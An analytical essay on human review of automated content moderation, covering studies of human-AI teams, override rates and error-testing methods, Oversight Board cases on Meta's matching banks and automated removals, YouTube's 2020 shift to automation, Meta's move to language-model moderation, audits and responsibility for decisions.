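A person working with a model can do better than the person alone but worse than the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23, measured in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

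When people were better than the AI, combining them beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. This makes sense if people are not very good at telling when to overrule the AI, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI will then often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Later evidence has mostly supported the main finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant the problem was fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked at 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all new, and found a similar pattern. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

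The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis excludes simple classifiers, so its results apply more to language models in moderation than to older toxicity filters.

In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This is only a correlation, but an experiment at Google DeepMind supports it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and a model check whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The model was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and majority votes 80.6%.

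The researchers then sent people the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. The model was right on 60.5% of these, while their majority vote was right on 71.3%. Using the human answers for those sentences and the model's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people could also see search results and quotations that the model had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

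Showing people the model's explanation, answer and confidence led them to rely too much on the model. This matters for the middle band of the three-way rule, because reviewers get the posts on which the model's suggestion is least reliable. A moderation screen could instead show the conversation, the account's history and the relevant rule, and leave out the score. The best design may change as reviewers gain experience. As the participants in this experiment got better with practice, even the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate.

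### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of a machine's suggestions that reviewers reject. Reviewers should rarely disagree with a model that is rarely wrong, so a low override rate is not enough to show that their review isn't real. Wagner's last criterion, however, treats very rare disagreement as a sign that the person has too little agency.

Suppose software suggests removing 1,000 posts and a reviewer decides on each of them. The table shows three possible results.

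| Model and reviewer | Wrong suggestions | Overrides | Wrongful removals | Violations left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, attentive reviewer | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor model, passive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 180 | 0 |
| Accurate model, careless reviewer | 20 | 200 | 16 | 196 |

The first two reviewers both have an override rate of 2%. The first catches 18 of 20 wrong suggestions and mistakenly rejects two good ones. The second catches 20 of 200 wrong suggestions and lets 180 wrongful removals through. The third overrides a random 20% of suggestions and so looks independent, but almost all of those overrides are mistakes.

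To tell these cases apart, the platform needs to know more about the reviewer. Let *e* be the share of suggestions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right suggestions that the reviewer mistakenly rejects. The override rate *o* is then

*o* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

One number cannot determine the three on the right. But if the platform can measure *c* and *f*, it can work out the model's error rate:

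*e* = (*o* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

If two reviewers each override 2% of the suggestions they see, the share of suggestions that are wrong depends on how many errors each reviewer catches. It is about 2% for a reviewer who catches 90% of the wrong suggestions and 20% for one who catches 10%.

### Testing whether review is real

The most direct way to measure *c* is to plant errors. The platform takes posts on which experts have agreed, attaches a wrong suggestion to each, and mixes them into the reviewer's queue. It measures *f* with similar posts that carry correct suggestions. If a reviewer catches only 5 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. That range is too wide to give a useful estimate of the model's error rate, but it is enough to show that the review is failing.

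The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found that people caught 82% of mistakes like swapped digits but only 31% of those they had to understand the task's rules to spot. A platform that planted only obvious mistakes, such as a holiday photograph labelled as a beheading, would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. A harder test would include satire, news reports and slurs that people use about themselves.

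In a blind second review, another person judges the same post without seeing the model's suggestion or the first reviewer's decision. If blind reviewers disagree with the model on 12% of posts and reviewers who see the suggestion disagree on 2%, the suggestion is probably swaying judgements on about one post in ten. Experts then need to look at the posts on which the two reviewers disagree, since the blind reviewers may be wrong.

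A second reviewer who sees the same suggestion is much less useful, because the suggestion pushes both reviewers towards the same answer. Schroeder and colleagues found that this effect also distorts measurements of the model. For the same tags, GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the answers of unaided people and 0.79 when measured against the answers of people who had seen its suggestions. A platform that measures its model's accuracy against its reviewers' ordinary decisions could overestimate it for the same reason.

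A third test is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's suggestion and let them change their minds afterwards. Jain and colleagues cite research in which requiring a first decision reduced over-reliance. If the records show that reviewers abandon right answers for the model's wrong ones about as often as they correct their own mistakes, they are following the model without weighing its advice. Because the extra step takes time, the platform could use it on only a sample of cases.

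The reviewer may know that software flagged the post, which suggests that it breaks the rules. Mixing some unflagged posts into the queue would make a post's presence there less informative. The platform should also check what happens after an override. If the software puts the post back in the queue until somebody agrees with the flag, the reviewer has no real authority to overrule it.

### When a person is the weaker judge

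Passing these tests does not make reviewers better judges than the software. The Snapchat moderators were experienced professionals, yet without explanations their accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%, and their average time per post from 7 to 45 seconds. The researchers measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels, so some apparent mistakes may have been the crowdworkers'. The outcome for a user may therefore depend on which moderator gets the post. Fatigue makes this worse. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that found heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement.

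People also have biases, which a machine's suggestions can sometimes reduce. Li and colleagues asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. People who judged without help showed five biases in favour of the more powerful party. Most of these biases were weaker in a second group, which saw suggestions labelled as coming from an AI, but one was stronger and a new one appeared. The researchers had written the suggestions using real moderators' input, so the experiment shows that good advice with an AI label can help, but it doesn't show that a real model would give such advice.

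Moderation work can also harm reviewers, and moderators in Kenya sued Meta over this. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people without highlights reported an average rise in negative feelings of 3.4 points on a scale from 6 to 30 after just 12 tweets. With highlights, the rise was 1.7 points. If highlights help by letting people read less of the post, protecting reviewers may conflict with careful review.

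The value of a fallible reviewer depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a model suggests 1,000 removals, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 30 of the 50 but also rejects 95 correct suggestions. Wrongful removals fall from 50 to 20, but total mistakes rise from 50 to 115, so on accuracy alone the platform should drop the reviewer.

If wrongly removing an ordinary post counts as a loss of 10 and missing a violation as a loss of 5, as in the earlier worked example, review raises the total loss from 500 to 675, doing more harm than good. If the action is an account suspension and a wrongful one counts as a loss of 100, the same reviewer lowers the total loss from 5,000 to 2,475. Review is then worthwhile as long as the resources each review uses are worth no more than about 2.5 on the same scale.

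*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that, in every language tested, fully automated moderation of hate speech would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss a substantial share of the hate. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were offensive but did not target a protected group. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, and newer models may do better.

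One simulation study concludes that moderation is now limited by how many posts people can review, rather than by software's ability to detect hate. In the simulation, the numbers of moderators that platforms report were too small to achieve high moderation rates. Platforms could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets for less than the maximum regulatory fine if they had enough reviewers and used software to select the posts for review.

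## How errors arise, spread and are corrected

Reviewers and software can make the same number of mistakes but cause different harm. A platform that removes 100 million posts with a precision of 97% wrongly removes 3 million, whether people or software made the decisions. Reviewers' mistakes tend to vary from case to case, because one reviewer is tired and another misses a joke, while an automated system repeats the same mistake wherever the same pattern occurs.

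### Scattered and repeated mistakes

Suppose 10,000 people post the same harmless picture. If reviewers judge each copy independently and have a 3% chance of wrongly removing it, they will remove about 300 copies, almost certainly between 250 and 350. Software that treats identical pictures the same way will remove all 10,000 copies or none. If it wrongly removes 3% of such pictures, it will also remove an average of 300 copies per picture, so its error rate is the same as the reviewers'.

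People can still find the picture easily after 300 removals, but after 10,000 it is gone from the platform. An appeal is also more likely to succeed with a second reviewer, who has a 97% chance of getting the picture right, than with a second pass through the same software, which will give the same result as the first.

Repeated mistakes are easier to find and fix than scattered ones. Hundreds of complaints about one picture stand out, and a single correction can restore every copy. Complaints about scattered removals are hard to distinguish from the usual ones, and somebody has to reopen each case.

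Real systems fall between these extremes. Reviewers work from the same guidelines and often see the same suggestion from a model, which makes their mistakes more alike. A language model may judge the same post differently the second time, especially if the prompt has changed.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a comment with a cartoon that imitated the National Police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Facebook removed it 16 months later, when it had three views and no user had reported it. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the removal to a human reviewer's mistake.

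The reviewer had added the cartoon to a Media Matching Service bank for content from criminal organisations. These banks are lists of hashes that Meta's software compares with users' posts. Meta can set a bank to delete matches, put a warning screen over them or ignore them. It can apply a bank to older posts as well as new uploads, which is presumably how the software reached a comment from 2020.

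Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this type. If each wrongly approved 3% of harmless images and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 9 images in 10,000. The rate could be much higher in practice, because an image that misleads one reviewer may well mislead the other for the same reason. In this case, either both reviewers were wrong or the safeguard did not work as Meta described.

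Of the 215 users who appealed the removal of their copies of the cartoon, 210 succeeded. The user whose case reached the Board was evidently one of the other five. Meta upheld that removal under a different rule, on violence and incitement, and later said both decisions were wrong. Human reviewers therefore got about 2% of these appeals wrong, whereas every match was treated as a violation once the cartoon was in the bank.

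The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then restored the remaining copies and reversed the strikes and account restrictions that had come with the removals.

Meta verified how many copies the software removed but barred the Board from disclosing the number, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. YouTube users appealed just under 3% of removals in 2020. At that rate, the 215 appeals on Facebook would imply more than 7,000 removals, but this is only a rough estimate because appeal habits may differ between the two platforms.

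A mistaken entry could spread further if companies share their lists. In a comment on the case, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022) noted that Meta takes part in a shared hash database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. CDT thought the cartoon had probably been in one of Meta's own lists, but it was unclear whether Meta kept that list separate from the shared database.

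### The breast cancer post

In the Colombian case, software multiplied a person's mistake. In the Brazilian breast cancer case, Facebook (now Meta) said that detection and removal were both entirely automated. The image contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing nipples, which the rules allowed in this context.

The user appealed, but Facebook had said publicly that not all appeals would get human review, partly because COVID-19 had reduced its capacity. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook learned of the error only when the Board took up the case. Facebook restored the post in early December 2020, after the October campaign the user had made it for was over.

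Facebook argued that the Board should look at the outcome, and that it did not matter whether a person or a machine had removed the post. That is partly true for this user, since a careless reviewer could have made the same mistake. But the method matters for other users, because a classifier that can't recognize "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese is likely to fail on other posts from the same campaign. Because the rules treated male and female nipples differently, its mistakes mainly affected women.

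Meta put its improved text detection into use in July 2021, according to its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. In 30 days, the change sent 2,500 posts to reviewers, which gives some idea of how often the old system would have acted without human review. The reviewers may have removed some of those posts, so the figure is not a count of prevented mistakes.

The problem also recurred in other forms. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) concerns 15 more posts that the company had removed under the same policy, including drawings, pictures of mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and personal accounts of treatment. Reviewers may have made some of these mistakes, but better detection of text in images would do little to protect a photograph of a tattoo without text.

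Automation can also leave a violation up. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an AI-generated image of an Indian woman that a user reported to Meta as pornography. The report closed automatically after 48 hours without review, and so did the user's appeal. After the Board selected the case, Meta removed the image and added it to a matching bank, so that software would find and remove other copies. Matching can therefore spread correct decisions as well as mistakes like the one about the cartoon.

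### YouTube in 2020

The two Board cases show how errors happen but not how common they are. The closest thing to a test of heavier automation on a large platform came in 2020, when COVID-19 kept many of YouTube's reviewers from working. This was a natural experiment because an outside event changed how moderation worked, so researchers could compare the results before and after.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options the company had when fewer reviewers were available. It could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some of them would break no rule. YouTube chose the second option. Because human review had become much scarcer, the middle band of the three-way rule shrank.

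*YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (Tubefilter, 2020) reports the following changes in YouTube's own counts. The last three rows are calculated from the first three.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
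| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements per 1,000 removals | 6.7 | 14.1 |

Removals nearly doubled, and reinstatements almost quadrupled. Compared with the same quarter of 2019, however, removals rose by only 27%, from the 8,988,500 videos reported in Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). The success rate of appeals is harder to explain by a low starting point. It was about 22% in the last quarter of 2019, going by the figures in Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020), although Google, which owns YouTube, later corrected the appeal data for that quarter.

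When YouTube reduced the number of reviewers, it also deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The figures therefore combine the effect of reducing human review with the effect of lowering the threshold for removal. A platform that reduced human review but kept the same high threshold would probably make fewer wrongful removals and miss more violations.

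That is closer to what Facebook did. Tubefilter, citing Protocol, says that Facebook and Instagram sent many moderators home and removed much less content. Removals for child sexual abuse fell by almost half, and removals of suicide-related content fell by 79%. After losing reviewers, the two companies accepted different kinds of mistakes.

YouTube also tried to make its mistakes less harmful. When software removed a video without human review, YouTube did not give the channel a strike, which counts towards losing the channel, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. It also put extra staff on appeals. This is a sensible way to run a less accurate system, because wrongly removing a video is easier to put right than wrongly removing a channel.

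In September 2020 YouTube told the Financial Times that it was bringing back human moderators. According to MyJoyOnline's summary of the interview, the company had acknowledged that heavier use of AI had significantly increased incorrect takedowns.

### Why appeals don't measure the error rate

YouTube's 50% overturn rate for the second quarter is the share of appeals that succeeded, so it doesn't show that half of the removals were mistakes. Creators appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, and the people who appeal are not a random sample. Those who know that their video broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but people who did nothing wrong may also not appeal, because they may not see the notice, know how to appeal or think it worth the time.

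If reviewers decided every appeal correctly, at least 161,000 of the 11.4 million removals (1.4%) were wrong and at least 164,000 were right, because those are the numbers of appeals that succeeded and failed. The appeals contain no information about the other 11 million videos, so on these figures alone the error rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 98.6%. Nobody thinks it was near the top of that range, but the reasons come from outside the appeal data.

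Even the low end of the range is approximate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, creators have 30 days to appeal, and YouTube counts a reinstatement in the quarter in which it happens. Some of the videos that YouTube reinstated between April and June had therefore been removed before the change.

One of those outside facts, from YouTube's own post, is that in normal times reviewers look at millions of flagged videos each quarter and find that they break no rule. Software that acted on all of those flags would wrongly remove millions of videos. YouTube surely did not act on all of them, since many would have had low scores. But reviewers had been stopping far more than 161,000 false alarms, so the true number of mistakes may have been several times higher than the number of reinstatements.

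A change in the overturn rate can be more informative than its level. Let *w* be the share of removals that are wrong, and suppose that wronged users are *k* times as likely to appeal as other users whose posts the platform removed. If appeals reviewers always decide correctly, then

successful appeals / failed appeals = *k* × *w* / (1 − *w*)

At YouTube this ratio rose from 0.33 (41,000 to 125,000) to 0.98 (161,000 to 164,000). If *k* stayed the same, *w*/(1 − *w*) roughly tripled. A rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% would fit this, and so would a rise from 10% to 25%. The first would mean that two-thirds of wronged creators appealed in the first quarter, and the second that about 7% did. YouTube's error rate therefore probably rose, but the appeals don't show how high it was. Even the rise is uncertain, because *k* may have changed when most automated removals stopped carrying a strike.

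Comparing two platforms by their overturn rates is even riskier. Suppose each removes a million posts and decides every appeal correctly. The first makes 20,000 mistakes, and because its notices are clear, 6,000 of the wronged users appeal, along with 2,000 users whose posts did break a rule. The second makes 200,000 mistakes, but because its notices are vague, only 4,000 of the wronged users appeal, along with 12,000 whose posts did break a rule. The first has an overturn rate of 75% and the second 25%, although the second makes ten times as many mistakes.

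The calculation also assumes that somebody judged each appeal properly. YouTube says each appeal goes to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision. Where a model handles appeals, a low overturn rate may only mean that the model produced the same result twice. EU law gives users some protection through a right to have qualified staff involved in appeals.

Users in the EU can also take a case to an out-of-court dispute body. These bodies' overturn rates can include cases decided for the user by default because the platform never sent the disputed post, so nobody judged whether it broke a rule. Only the cases in which the body looked at the content are evidence of whether the original decision was wrong, and even those come from users persistent enough to take a dispute outside the platform.

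### Meta's move to language models

Unlike YouTube's temporary experiment, Meta's is meant to last, and it uses language models that can take in more context than the classifiers of 2020. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years, each only after it had consistently done better than current methods. It said people would still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

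That short list does not include appeals against the removal of a single post. The list is only illustrative, so Meta may keep people on some of those appeals, but it does not promise this in the announcement. Meta does say there that technology is better suited to some work, including repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. On the same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would soon cut back on outside moderation vendors, which have included Accenture.

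The change seems to have begun earlier than the announcement suggests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the Financial Times report, reports that Meta rerouted about half of its review requests in 2025. Yet in March 2026 Meta was still describing early tests, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said it was beginning to deploy the more advanced systems. The two accounts may refer to different systems, but if they refer to the same ones, Meta moved much of the work before publishing any results.

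The results Meta reported in March are impressive but selective. Meta said its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. In one example, a login from a new place, a new password and changes to a profile each looked harmless to a reviewer, but the AI detected an account takeover from the combination. Unlike scams and stolen accounts, satire and political speech usually don't leave this sort of trail of activity, so success with scams is weak evidence of how well the systems handle the posts that are hardest to judge.

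Meta later claimed that the model made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations, which is a more modest claim and seems to cover more of the work. The error figure is relative, so the model's actual error rate depends on how often the reviewers were wrong. If they were wrong in 2% of cases, the model would be wrong in about 1.7%. If they were wrong in 20%, it would be wrong in 17.4%, or more than 17 million of every 100 million decisions.

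The claim could also be true while wrongful removals increase. In this invented example, reviewers and a model classify the same posts, 290 of which break a rule.

| | Violations caught | Violations missed | Wrongful removals | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 230 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Model | 253 | 37 | 50 | 87 |

The model catches 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer errors, but it wrongly removes 25% more posts. If Meta's error figure counted only wrongful removals, it could not fall while wrongful removals rose. Meta could clarify this by publishing wrongful removals and missed violations separately. It would also help to know who decided the right answers in the tests, and whether the results hold in each language. Meta says the new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but this doesn't measure how accurate they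 are in each language.

The critics' evidence has different gaps. An insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove harmless posts or shadow-ban them (show them to fewer people without telling the author), and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. The employees who told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance outside English made a similar complaint. These people are in a position to know what goes wrong, and their accounts agree. But human reviewers also remove harmless posts, and examples of the models' mistakes cannot by themselves show that the models make more mistakes than people did.

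A rise in the number of complaints that campaign groups collect from users may mean that a platform is making more mistakes, or that more people have heard of the group. Mistaken shadow-bans are missing from counts of complaints or appeals, because an author who doesn't know about a restriction won't contest it.

Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, according to the Decoder. In principle, training on many decisions averages out scattered mistakes, such as when one reviewer wrongly removed a joke but several others left similar jokes up. But if most reviewers made the same mistake, the model learns it as if it were the rule. As models take over more of the reviewing, there will also be fewer new human decisions to correct the models with.

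### Stopping a repeated error

When a user wins an appeal, the platform restores one post. If the removal came from a wrong entry in a matching bank or a systematic error in a classifier, the software will also remove the same content when other people post it. The platform has to recognize that these mistakes share a cause, stop the software from repeating them, and restore the posts of users who never appealed.

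Appeals are good for the first of these jobs, but bad for measuring error rates. A 98% overturn rate across a whole platform would be hard to interpret, but for one cartoon it is close to proof of a mistake, because the posts all contain the same image and people keep reaching the same decision. The Board recommended that Meta reassess a banked image when a high rate of appeals succeed, and that it limit how long this takes.

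Meta agreed to do this gradually, bank by bank. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes several tools, though not every team had all of them in place by June 2023. Alerts detect spikes in appeals. An "appeals circuit breaker" pauses enforcement against a cluster of matching content once a small number of appeals have succeeded and the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is reasonable. People then review the content again and, if it is harmless, move it to an "ignore" bank so that the software does not remove it in future.

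How quickly a circuit breaker stops wrongful removals depends on how often people appeal. If 3% of users appeal and the breaker needs five successful appeals, the software will remove about 170 copies before it stops. An image that only 50 people post will probably never trigger the breaker. The delay between the alert and the fix also matters. Meta says that for some established banks, teams identify content with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible re-review. If software wrongly removes 200 copies of an image a day, a fix after two days leaves 400 wrongful removals, and a fix after a month leaves 6,000.

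### Random audits

To measure its error rate, a platform has to check decisions nobody complained about. After the breast cancer case, the Board recommended that Facebook continuously analyse a statistically representative sample of its automated removals, reverse the mistakes and learn from them. It also asked the company to publish how many automated removals it made under each rule and what share it reversed after human review.

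Such an audit can be fairly small. Suppose a platform picks 2,000 of its 100 million removals at random, and experts who can't see the original decisions find that 60 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 3%, and the true rate is probably between about 2.3% and 3.8%, which would mean 2.3 to 3.8 million wrongful removals. The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of removals, so a huge platform needs no larger sample than a medium-sized one. But it needs a separate sample for each language or rule it wants to assess, because the overall error rate could be 3% even if the rate in Urdu were 20%.

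A random audit will usually miss a single repeated mistake. If 7,000 of the 100 million removals were copies of one cartoon, a random sample of 2,000 would have only a 13% chance of including any of them. Appeals would reveal that cartoon quickly but not the overall error rate, so a platform needs both appeals and random audits.

Neither of these finds missed violations. To find those, the platform has to sample posts it left up, which takes more work because violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about two. Auditors can learn more from the same amount of work by sampling posts with higher scores more heavily and correcting for the uneven sampling in the calculation, as long as they also include some posts with low scores.

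Outsiders can judge the results only if the platform publishes them. Meta declined to publish error rates for its matching banks, arguing that figures for one part of a system could confuse people because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. That is a fair reason to publish a figure for the whole system as well, but a weaker reason to withhold the figure for the banks. In the Colombian case, the later step was an appeal, and Meta removed the cartoon from the bank only after the Board intervened.

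### Rolling back

If an audit finds that a change made things worse, the platform can roll back to the earlier model, threshold or list. The rollback may take minutes, but reversing the removals made in the meantime is harder, and possible only if the platform has kept the removed posts and a record of which model version, score or bank entry led to each removal.

Suppose a platform lowers its removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 on a Monday, and by Friday an audit shows that half of the posts removed in that range broke no rule. With good records, the platform can find every post removed that week with a score between 0.90 and 0.95. It can then decide again what to do with them, using a better estimate of the probability that such a post broke a rule. With the values from the earlier worked example, the expected loss is 5 for keeping a post down, 2.5 for restoring it and 1 for reviewing it.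 The platform should have people review the posts if it can, and restore them all if it can't.

A complete rollback also has to reverse the consequences of the removals, as Meta did with the strikes in the Colombian case. The platform should take the mistaken removals out of its training data, or the next model may learn to repeat them. A rollback can't make up for the time a post was down, which for the breast cancer post was the whole campaign.

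When one moderation model replaces another, the new one needs its own audit even if their overall error rates are the same, because they may fail on different posts. For example, The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to Meta's own model, Muse Spark.

A company can return from automated to human review only while moderators are available. YouTube could do so in 2020 because it still had them. Meta's shift to automation is already leading to layoffs, especially among outside contractors, so each year it will have fewer experienced reviewers to call on if the models perform worse in use than in its tests.

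## Who is responsible for a moderation decision

A user whose post is wrongly removed may want compensation, an explanation or the post back, and may have to go to a different person or company for each. It therefore helps to ask separately who is legally liable for a decision, who can explain it and who can change it.

In the street photograph example, suppose a supplier's model scored the picture, the platform's policy team had set the thresholds, and a reviewer working for a contractor decided to remove it.

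| | Legally liable | Can explain | Can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Rarely in person | Why this picture seemed to break the rule | Yes, before the removal, if the review is real |
| Contractor | To the platform under its contract, and to its staff as their employer | How it trained the reviewer and how much time it allowed | Only through its reviewers |
| Policy team | Rarely in person | The rule and the thresholds | Mainly for future posts |
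| Model supplier | Usually to the platform under its contract | How it trained and tested the model | Only for future posts, by changing the model |
| Platform | To users, people harmed by posts and regulators, as far as the law allows | All of the above, if it kept records | Yes, at any time |

If software removes the picture based on the score alone, the reviewer and the contractor are no longer involved, but liability hardly changes. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, puts its duties on the company that runs the platform. In the United States, a law called Section 230 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they leave up or take down, whether or not a reviewer was involved, so users there often have nobody to sue.

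An automated removal is harder to explain than a reviewer's. The policy team knows why the platform removes pictures that score above 0.9, and the supplier knows how it trained the model, but neither may know why a particular picture scored 0.93. A language model can give a reason for its answer, but that reason may not be what produced the answer. People also make up reasons afterwards, but the platform can at least ask a reviewer what they noticed in the picture.

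A person can stop an automated system from removing a particular post only if they are watching the system at the time. Human reviewers can't always change the outcome either. The second reviewer of the Pakistani parliament speech could have explained why it seemed to break the rule, but cross-check prevented the reviewer from taking it down.

In the case of the Colombian police cartoon, each of the three questions had a different answer. Meta was answerable for the removal, the explanation lay with a reviewer who had never judged this user's comment, and the engineers who got the alert could have stopped further removals.

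### Reasons for involving a person

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) sets out the roles a person might have in an automated system. The last column of the table applies them to moderation.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What it takes in moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and adapt to unusual situations | Review by someone who is good at spotting the software's mistakes |
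| Resilience | Step in when the system fails, or stop it | Someone who can switch off a classifier or a matching bank |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | Enough time to form reasons and record them |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | Human judgement, at least for serious sanctions |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Real authority over the decision |
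| Stand-in | Show that the system respects the rules or human values | Possibly no more than being there |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Prior review, or a delay built into the software |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a person | A job, whatever it achieves |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | Someone to talk to, usually after the action |

Few of these roles require a person to judge every post in advance. An engineer who can pause a faulty matching bank provides resilience without reviewing any posts, and support staff can help users after a removal. The strongest reasons for prior review are correction and friction. Reviewers can correct only the mistakes they notice, and the people in the Dianping experiment had their own biases. Friction helps when software would otherwise remove 10,000 copies of a harmless picture in an hour, but it also leaves a video of an attack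 up for longer.

The roles can also conflict. A reviewer with a quota of 14 seconds per post cannot slow the system down much or give considered reasons. A platform that has someone look at every violent image out of respect for the people who posted them may harm that reviewer.

Crootof and colleagues warn of what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that policymakers fall into it when they try to fix a weakness in an algorithm by adding a person, because the law rarely accounts for how the two work together. The finding that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two alone supports this warning. Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to regulate the whole system, including the person's role in it.

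### Does accountability require a reviewer?

In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), a post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, Griffin and Stallman argue that accountability alone is no reason to have a human reviewer, because the DSA already has rules on platforms' liability and puts them under regulatory oversight. They also doubt that dignity or protecting jobs justifies having reviewers, because moderators' working conditions are so poor. They think the most relevant aims under the DSA are to improve the system and to give users understandable, properly reasoned decisions.

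The argument about liability seems right in the EU, where regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act, whether or not a human reviewer approved the decision. The argument is weaker outside the EU, where a platform may not be liable at all. But adding a reviewer would not solve that problem, since a user gains little from being able to blame a contractor's employee who earns $1.50 an hour.

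Accountability can also mean that somebody is able to explain a decision and correct it, which legal liability does not guarantee. Meta was answerable for the Colombian cartoon throughout but still left it in the bank. Having a person review each matching comment might have helped, but it would have been much cheaper to put one person in charge of the bank, with a duty to respond to alerts and the authority to delete entries. Griffin and Stallman's reply is therefore a good answer to the proposal to review every post for the sake of accountability, provided that the platform makes particular people responsible for its lists, thresholds and models.

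Their reply doesn't affect the case for reviewers who correct mistakes. In the earlier example of account suspensions, a fallible reviewer halved the total loss, and would have done so under any liability law.

### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer employed to be accountable may end up taking the blame for other people's decisions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France plane that crashed.

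Moderators are in a similar position. Suppose a model wrongly suggests removing a news video, and the reviewer has 14 seconds to decide and loses quality points for disagreeing with the model. If the reviewer confirms the removal and the platform attributes the mistake to human error, it blames the person with the least control over the model, the quota and the scoring. Several of Wagner's signs of quasi-automation, such as too little time or authority, are also reasons to doubt that the reviewer deserves the blame.

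In the Colombian case, a reviewer's mistake set off the removals, but Meta had designed both the bank that spread the mistake and the safeguards that failed to stop it.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in human-in-the-loop systems are often outside the person's control, and that the law should assign responsibility according to how the system involves people, to avoid "scapegoating" them. For moderation, this could mean treating a rubber-stamped removal as the platform's automated decision. If a reviewer had the time, information and authority to judge a post but didn't open it, the reviewer bears more of the blame, although the platform would still be liable to the user.

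A company can also blame the software for a manager's decision. If a manager lowers the removal threshold to save on reviewers and the software then removes thousands of harmless posts, the company may call it a technical error, although the software did what the manager had set it to do.

### What an EU platform knows

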